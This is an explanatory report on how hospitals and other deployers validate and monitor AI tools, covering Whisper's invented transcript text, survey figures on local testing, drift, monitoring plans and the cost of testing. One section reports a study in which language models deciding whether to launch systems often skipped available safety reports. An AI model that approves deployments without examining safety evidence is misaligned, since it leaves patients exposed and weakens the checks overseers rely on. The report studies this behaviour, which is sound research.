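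The researchers found no comparable invented text in transcripts from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and RevAI. But they reported this only for the 187 recordings on which Whisper had failed, so the comparison favoured the other services.

*How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) reports that Whisper is still widely used and still produces sentences for audio that contains no speech. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Barański and colleagues in which a later version, large-v3, produced text for 40.3% of clips without speech. This result gives deployers good reason to filter out silence and background noise before transcription, though it is not an error rate for consultations, which consist mostly of speech.

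### Why a warning may not work

OpenAI warned of the right problem before hospitals adopted Whisper, yet the warning told them little about how to test for it. A hospital that followed the advice to run a robust evaluation would probably have used the standard measure, the word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + added words + missing words) ÷ words actually spoken

Mei, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies*, recommend measuring hallucinations separately because word error rate counts every wrong word equally. If the software adds "The patient is allergic to penicillin and aspirin" to a 1,000-word consultation, those eight words raise the error rate by only 0.8 percentage points, the same as eight missing "ums". Using transcripts from October 2023, they also found that all six services they tested had word error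 rates 6 to 10 percentage points higher for speakers with aphasia, a difference that a single average for all patients would hide.

Warnings can also become weaker when other companies distribute a model. OpenAI recommends against using Whisper in high-risk domains, but Microsoft, in its catalogue entry for *openai-whisper-large*, advises only that it be "used with caution" there. NVIDIA describes its version of Whisper as ready for commercial use and links to OpenAI's model card. A doctor using a note-taking app is unlikely to have read any of these pages, and the patient has even less reason to look for them.

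NVIDIA also states that anyone who downloads the model assumes the risk of any harm from its output. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* similarly describes disclaimers about legal advice as one way for OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to shift liability to users. Shifting liability can be reasonable when the user is better placed to find the error, but it is much less reasonable when a doctor must vouch for a transcript after the software has deleted the recording.

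Developers can fairly reply to part of this criticism that they cannot test a tool everywhere it is used. People may use OpenAI's Whisper in courtrooms, call centres and clinics, in nearly 100 languages. The hospital has the patients, microphones and staff, so it has to run the local test. A manager who has read the warning in the model card can't credibly claim that invented text was unforeseeable, and a safety officer can cite the warning when asking for a test before the hospital signs a contract.

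That reply justifies leaving the test to the deployer, but the developer should still define it. OpenAI knew how Whisper tends to fail, and could have advised users to transcribe 300 of their own recordings, include speakers who pause often, and count invented sentences separately from misheard words. If a hospital found no invented sentences, the rule of three would put the true share of affected recordings below about 1%, with 95% confidence. A developer that has a contract with the deployer could also require it to keep the results and provide them for checking on request.

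## What deployers do before and after launch

Few rules require US hospitals to test their predictive models on local data, but about two-thirds of hospitals that use such models say they have checked most or all of them for accuracy. Fewer hospitals monitor the models after launch, although test results become less reliable as patients, record systems and the software change.

### How many hospitals test

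The figures come from the American Hospital Association's annual survey on information technology. Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025), in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, analysed the 2024 answers, including those of 1,752 hospitals that used predictive models. Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems*, compared 2023 with 2024:

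| Check, for most or all models | 2023, Huang and colleagues | 2024, Huang and colleagues | 2024, Everson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 62.6% | 70.7% | 65.6% |
| Bias | 45% | 56.9% | 52.9% |
| Monitoring after launch | Not given | 58.1% | 53.3% |

The two sets of figures for 2024 differ by four or five percentage points, probably because the teams included different hospitals. Everson and colleagues also found that 46.7% of hospitals ran all three checks on most or all of their models, while 32.6% ran none of them that consistently.

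Hospitals probably test their models less thoroughly than these figures suggest. A hospital that tried a model on 20 old charts could give the same answer as one that used thousands. Hospitals could also count a test on data from anywhere in their health system, but the number of useful alerts can vary a lot within one system, as it did across Summa Health's four emergency departments. The figures also don't show whether hospitals tested accuracy before launch.

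There is less evidence about which hospitals do not evaluate their models. Everson and colleagues cite earlier research showing that in 2023, independent hospitals evaluated their models less often than hospitals in health systems. The published breakdowns by hospital size cover adoption, not evaluation. Huang and colleagues report that 94.4% of large hospitals used machine learning, compared with 65% of small ones.

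Between 70% and 80% of hospitals got models from the company that supplies their medical records software, but the share of hospitals that did not know who had built their models rose from 1.0% in 2023 to 16.8% in 2024. These hospitals can't ask the developer which patients' data the models were trained on.

*Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps* retrospectively applied a readiness checklist to two AI deployments in Britain's National Health Service and found a similar weakness. Data governance and procurement were relatively complete at launch, while local validation and the rules for monitoring or stopping the tool were less so. Two deployments prove little, but the pattern is plausible because a purchase requires a signed contract but can often go ahead without a test.

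All of these figures describe hospitals. They are no guide to how often banks, law firms or dispatch centres test their tools.

### Generative AI spreads faster than the evidence on testing

By 2025, 77% of US hospitals used generative AI, according to *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026). Use of generative AI built into the medical records system roughly doubled, from 32% of hospitals in 2024 to 61% in 2025. The paper says use more than doubled, but it compares the 77% for all generative AI with the 32% for built-in tools only. The most common application was software that drafts a clinical note from a recording of the consultation, used by 73% of hospitals. A third of hospitals used AI to summarise patients' charts for handovers between nurses.

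Richwine and colleagues do not report how many hospitals tested or monitored their generative AI tools, but the 2024 survey provides indirect evidence. Its published percentages imply that nearly a quarter of hospitals that used predictive models and had already adopted generative AI did none of the three checks consistently for their predictive models. It seems unlikely that many of them were more careful with generative AI, which is harder to test because there is no single right answer to compare its output against.

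Hospitals also rely more on outside vendors for generative AI, with 85% of those using it having third-party tools, compared with 68% for predictive AI. The federal disclosure rule covers models supplied with certified records software, so a hospital may receive less information about a note-taking app than about its sepsis model. Critical access hospitals, which are small and mostly rural, still lagged similar hospitals by 8 percentage points in adopting predictive AI, but were about as likely to adopt generative AI. The hospitals with the fewest people to test generative AI are therefore no longer adopting it later than others.

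### Why a passed test expires

A test measures the performance of one version of a tool, used on one group of cases and connected to one set of data. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* points out that a model can behave differently even if nobody modifies it, because patients, clinical practice, devices, coding systems and incoming data all change. For example, if a dispatch centre switched to a telephone system that compresses calls more heavily, its cardiac arrest software would receive audio unlike the recordings in its test, much as the Toronto kidney model received images in a new format.

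With language models, the developer can also replace the model itself. A law firm that tested a research tool in March may be using a different model in June under the same product name. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (Kellogg, Ye and colleagues, 2025) notes that organisations may not know when a vendor updates a model. A deployer can ask for a contract that requires notice of updates, and *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* recommends that the deployer keep its own record of the version in use.

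The same framework lists changes that should trigger a reassessment, and *Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* (2026) adds updated guidelines. The new test can be much smaller than the first:

| Change | What it can affect | A reasonable minimum test |
|---|---|---|
| The developer updates or replaces the model | Any output | Rerun the saved test cases, then run the new version silently |
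| A new records, telephone or payment system | The data the tool receives | Follow some live cases from data entry to alert |
| New equipment, such as a scanner | Images or readings | Test cases from the new equipment |
| Different patients or customers | Sensitivity and the share of correct flags | Measure both in the new group |
| A new guideline or definition | What counts as a correct flag | Relabel the saved cases |
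| A change in who receives the alerts | Whether anyone acts on them | Check response times and overrides |

Saved test cases greatly reduce the work of checking updates. If the old and new versions agree on 470 of 500 cases, experts need to review only the other 30 to find out which version is more accurate. The saved cases go out of date, so the deployer should replace some of them every year.

### A simple monitoring plan

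Some changes happen too slowly for anyone to notice an event, so the deployer also has to count. Suppose a hospital's tool raises 200 alerts a month, and 20% were correct in the original test. The hospital should expect about 40 correct alerts, and by chance the monthly count will usually fall between 29 and 51:

40 ± 2 × √(200 × 0.20 × 0.80) = 40 ± 11

The hospital could investigate whenever the count is 28 or lower. If nothing has changed, the count will be that low only about once every four or five years. If the true share of correct alerts has fallen to 15%, it will be that low in about two months out of five, so the hospital would notice after two or three months on average.

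A low count is a reason to investigate but does not prove that the tool has failed, because successful treatment also makes correct alerts look false. The hospital should also sample unflagged cases and check results for each site and patient group. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* warns that a tool may stay accurate overall while getting worse in one hospital, on one generation of equipment or for one group.

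Outcomes can take months to arrive, but software can count missing inputs, total alerts and overrides every day. If alerts fall from seven a day to none, an engineer can look for a broken connection that afternoon. Smaller changes are harder to interpret. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of reviews, treats which measures should trigger action as a question for future research, so a hospital that sets a numerical limit is making its own judgment.

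The deployer should also decide in advance what happens when the tool crosses a limit. *Clinical Harness* calls for preset triggers for recalibrating, suspending, retesting or retiring a tool, along with named clinical and technical owners and a way to restore the previous version. Without a named owner, a warning may go unanswered because each department assumes another is handling it.

*Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) divides the work between developers, who track drift and system stability, and the organisations that adopt a tool, which check its safety in daily use. This works for software faults that affect every customer, but a developer can't see that a tool has started missing sepsis at one hospital unless the hospital sends it the outcomes. The paper also notes that privacy and technical barriers often keep such data separate.

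Notes drafted by AI need a different check because the software raises no flags to count. *Beyond Time Saved* suggests that clinicians write their own short version of about one note in 20 before reading the AI's, then compare the two. It also suggests checking notes from complex visits, such as the disclosure of a serious diagnosis, and asking patients for feedback. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day would write one extra short note a day, which is manageable but easy to skip in a busy week.

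### Monitoring a language model by capability

A hospital may use the same language model for dozens of tasks, and monitoring each separately could take more staff than it has. Kellogg and colleagues propose organising monitoring by capability, such as summarising, extracting information, translating or answering questions. Each capability supports several tasks, and the hospital would combine the errors from every task that depends on the same capability and the same model.

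In one hypothetical example, a hospital uses a model to write summaries of hospital stays, consultation notes and discharge instructions. The model occasionally leaves out information in each task, but too rarely for anyone to see a pattern. When the hospital combines the reports of omissions from all three tasks, it finds that they occur when the input exceeds a certain length. It then shortens the inputs for all three.

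Some invented numbers show why combining helps. Each task produces 1,000 outputs a month and normally has 10 omissions. Using the same kind of limit as before, the hospital investigates above 16 omissions for one task or above 40 for all three together:

| What goes wrong | Omissions in each task | Does a single task exceed 16? | Total | Does the total exceed 40? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fault in the model affects every task | 15, 15, 15 | No | 45 | Yes |
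| A fault affects only discharge instructions | 10, 10, 20 | Yes | 40 | No |

Monitoring by capability finds faults shared across tasks but misses those specific to one task. Once a hospital has logged its errors, counting them by both capability and task takes little extra work, so Kellogg and colleagues go too far in calling task-based monitoring impractical and undesirable for language models. They accept that very high-risk uses will probably still need human oversight and separate monitoring.

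The plan has two tiers. Automated measures and a second language model screen outputs often and cheaply, and people review the flagged outputs. The second model is an output checker, so the hospital has to validate it too, separately for each quality it assesses.

Kellogg and colleagues acknowledge several other limits. Nobody has a complete list of capabilities, and many of the measures still need human review. They do not offer thresholds or say how often to check. Staff may use a model privately, so its errors are never logged. And if clinicians lose the skill that a tool has taken over, the hospital may be unable to switch the tool off when monitoring shows that it should. To prevent this, they propose requiring professionals to practise important tasks without AI. The proposal is sensible, but they present no results from a hospital that has tried it.

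### Whether clinicians stay involved

Clinicians often help design and test a tool, but there is little published evidence that they continue to oversee it after launch. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects involved doctors during development and testing, but none reported a formal mechanism for clinicians to keep overseeing the tool once it was in use.

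Yesil's conclusion that oversight "vanishes" when the software goes live is stronger than the finding supports, because researchers may not report an arrangement that exists. *Participatory Design of AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, a separate review, found that researchers report the involvement of clinical staff inconsistently and often selectively. Yesil also gives no title or authors for the review of 12 studies, so it is difficult to check how the reviewers chose the studies or what they counted as formal. The result is best read as a sign that such oversight is rarely documented.

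One exception is an agent inside a medical records system, described in *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026). Its developers combined live feedback from clinicians with technical monitoring. When they found a problem, they changed the software and tested the change in a controlled experiment. The developers consider such examples rare. *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine* reports that the RAPIDx AI trial built feedback from doctors and nurses into its deployment at several sites. Penda Health's coaches in Kenya did similar work.

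Occasional review by clinicians is likely to miss important failures, while reviewing every message tires them and causes other errors, according to *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (2026). The paper recommends checking whether reviewers' findings lead to changes, such as new thresholds or growing agreement between automated and human ratings. Growing agreement is the weaker sign, because reviewers who see the automated ratings may start to defer to them. To guard against this, reviewers should rate a random sample without seeing the automated ratings.

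### Whether an AI would ask for the test results

A deployer could also have an AI approve launches, but the AI might approve a tool without reading the safety evidence. In *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?*, Tafveez (2026) put four language models in the role of a professional deciding whether to deploy a system in fields such as healthcare and financial fraud. Each model could inspect a safety report first or launch immediately. A successful launch earned 100 points, a failed one lost 150, and a cancelled one scored zero. Tafveez varied the price of the report, how likely it was to reveal a problem, and how serious that problem might be.

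| Model | Read the report, all scenarios | When the possible problem was negligible | When it was serious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96% | 85% | Nearly 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 51% | 98% |
| GPT-5.5 | 68% | 39% | Nearly 100% |
| o3 | 48% | 15% | 89% |

When the models read the report and it described a problem that called for stopping the launch, they stopped in 88% to 100% of cases. The greater danger was that they would not read the report.

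In a separate set of 50 scenarios, all four models always looked at the evidence when doing so meant giving up no points and taking on no further duties. When they had to give up 60 points to look, Opus 4.8 looked 72% of the time, GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 4.6 about a third of the time, and o3 18% of the time. These rates are not typical, because Tafveez deliberately included scenarios in which models tended to skip the evidence.

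Skipping a report can be reasonable if it uses more points than it would save on average. If every undiscovered problem caused a failed launch, finding one would save 150 points, so a report would be worth 15 points when the probability of a problem is 10% and 105 points when it is 70%. A model doing this calculation should spend 30 or 60 points on a report at 70% but not at 10%. Yet raising the probability from 10% to 70% increased inspection by only 13 to 21 percentage points in the three models that had room to change, although they nearly always justified their choices with this kind of reasoning.

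The experiment was artificial, since the models knew they could ask for evidence and how many points they would lose by asking. It did not test whether a model would notice that nobody had run a local test. A deployer can avoid much of the problem by requiring the validation report in every approval request, so that neither an AI nor a busy manager has to choose to look for it.

### What the demand costs

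Small organisations often need a lot of time and money to gather enough evidence to validate a tool locally. A hospital with 20 sepsis cases a year would need about seven years to collect the 139 cases required to estimate a sensitivity of 90% to within 5 percentage points. Such a hospital can either go without the tool or launch it after a weaker test. In surveys, smaller, independent and less profitable hospitals adopt less AI, but they also have less money and fewer technical staff, so the surveys can't show how much of the difference is due to the burden of testing.

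Delay also has a cost if the tool works. Advocates in Australia want the country to move faster on a plan for AI in healthcare, according to InSight+'s *Australia urged to accelerate a national roadmap for AI in health care* (2026). Whether a test is worth the wait depends on what it prevents. Ignoring the cost of running it, a test that reliably identifies bad tools does more good than harm if:

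chance the tool is bad × monthly harm × months before anyone would notice > chance the tool is good × monthly benefit × months of testing

Suppose a tool has an 80% chance of preventing two serious events a month and a 20% chance of causing one a month, and that without a test, any harm would take two years to discover. A three-month test before launch would allow an average of 0.8 × 2 × 3 = 4.8 events that the tool would have prevented, and would avoid 0.2 × 1 × 24 = 4.8 that it would have caused, so the harm and benefit of testing are equal. A one-month test that caught the same faults would allow only 1.6 events, so it would be clearly worthwhile. But if good monitoring would reveal the harm within six months of launch, testing would avoid only 1.2 events, and even a one-month test would do slightly more harm than good.

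A hospital that monitors a tool after launch can justify a shorter test beforehand than one that doesn't. The right length also depends on how much the tool would benefit patients, which deployers rarely know because few cleared AI devices have evidence that they improve patients' health. A developer's claim that delay will cause deaths therefore deserves as much scrutiny as its accuracy figures.

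### Sharing the work and scaling it to risk

Small organisations can pool their cases. Seven hospitals that each see 20 sepsis cases a year would together have 140 after one year, a total that would take one hospital seven years to reach. But if the tool caught 19 of 20 cases at six of the hospitals and 12 of 20 at the seventh, the combined sensitivity would be 90%, even though it was only 60% at the seventh. The hospitals should therefore share their separate results as well as the total. Each should also check its own data connections and count its own alerts, which takes weeks and does not require many true cases.

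Kellogg and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for language models, in which institutions share what they learn from monitoring without sharing patient data or models. The institutions would need to log their use of AI in a standard format. Richwine and colleagues mention the federal Rural Health Transformation Program as a possible way to build this capacity in rural hospitals.

The Paragon Health Institute, a US policy organisation, describes a proposal for low-cost surveillance of devices that are both unpredictable and capable of serious harm. Developers would periodically retest the devices on existing data, and health systems would contribute results to shared registries. Retesting on existing data can reveal that an update has changed the software, but the registries would have to detect changes in the patients. They would work only if hospitals recorded outcomes consistently.

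Deployers can also match the amount of checking to the harm a tool could cause. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* suggests that administrative tasks might need only an audit afterwards, while decisions about diagnosis and treatment need stronger controls in advance. A clinic could start using appointment reminders after a quick check and keep its testing time for the tool that reads heart tracings. However, the classification should depend on how staff use the output. For example, software that predicts missed appointments is no longer purely administrative when a clinic uses it to double-book the patients most likely to miss them, because those who do turn up have to wait.
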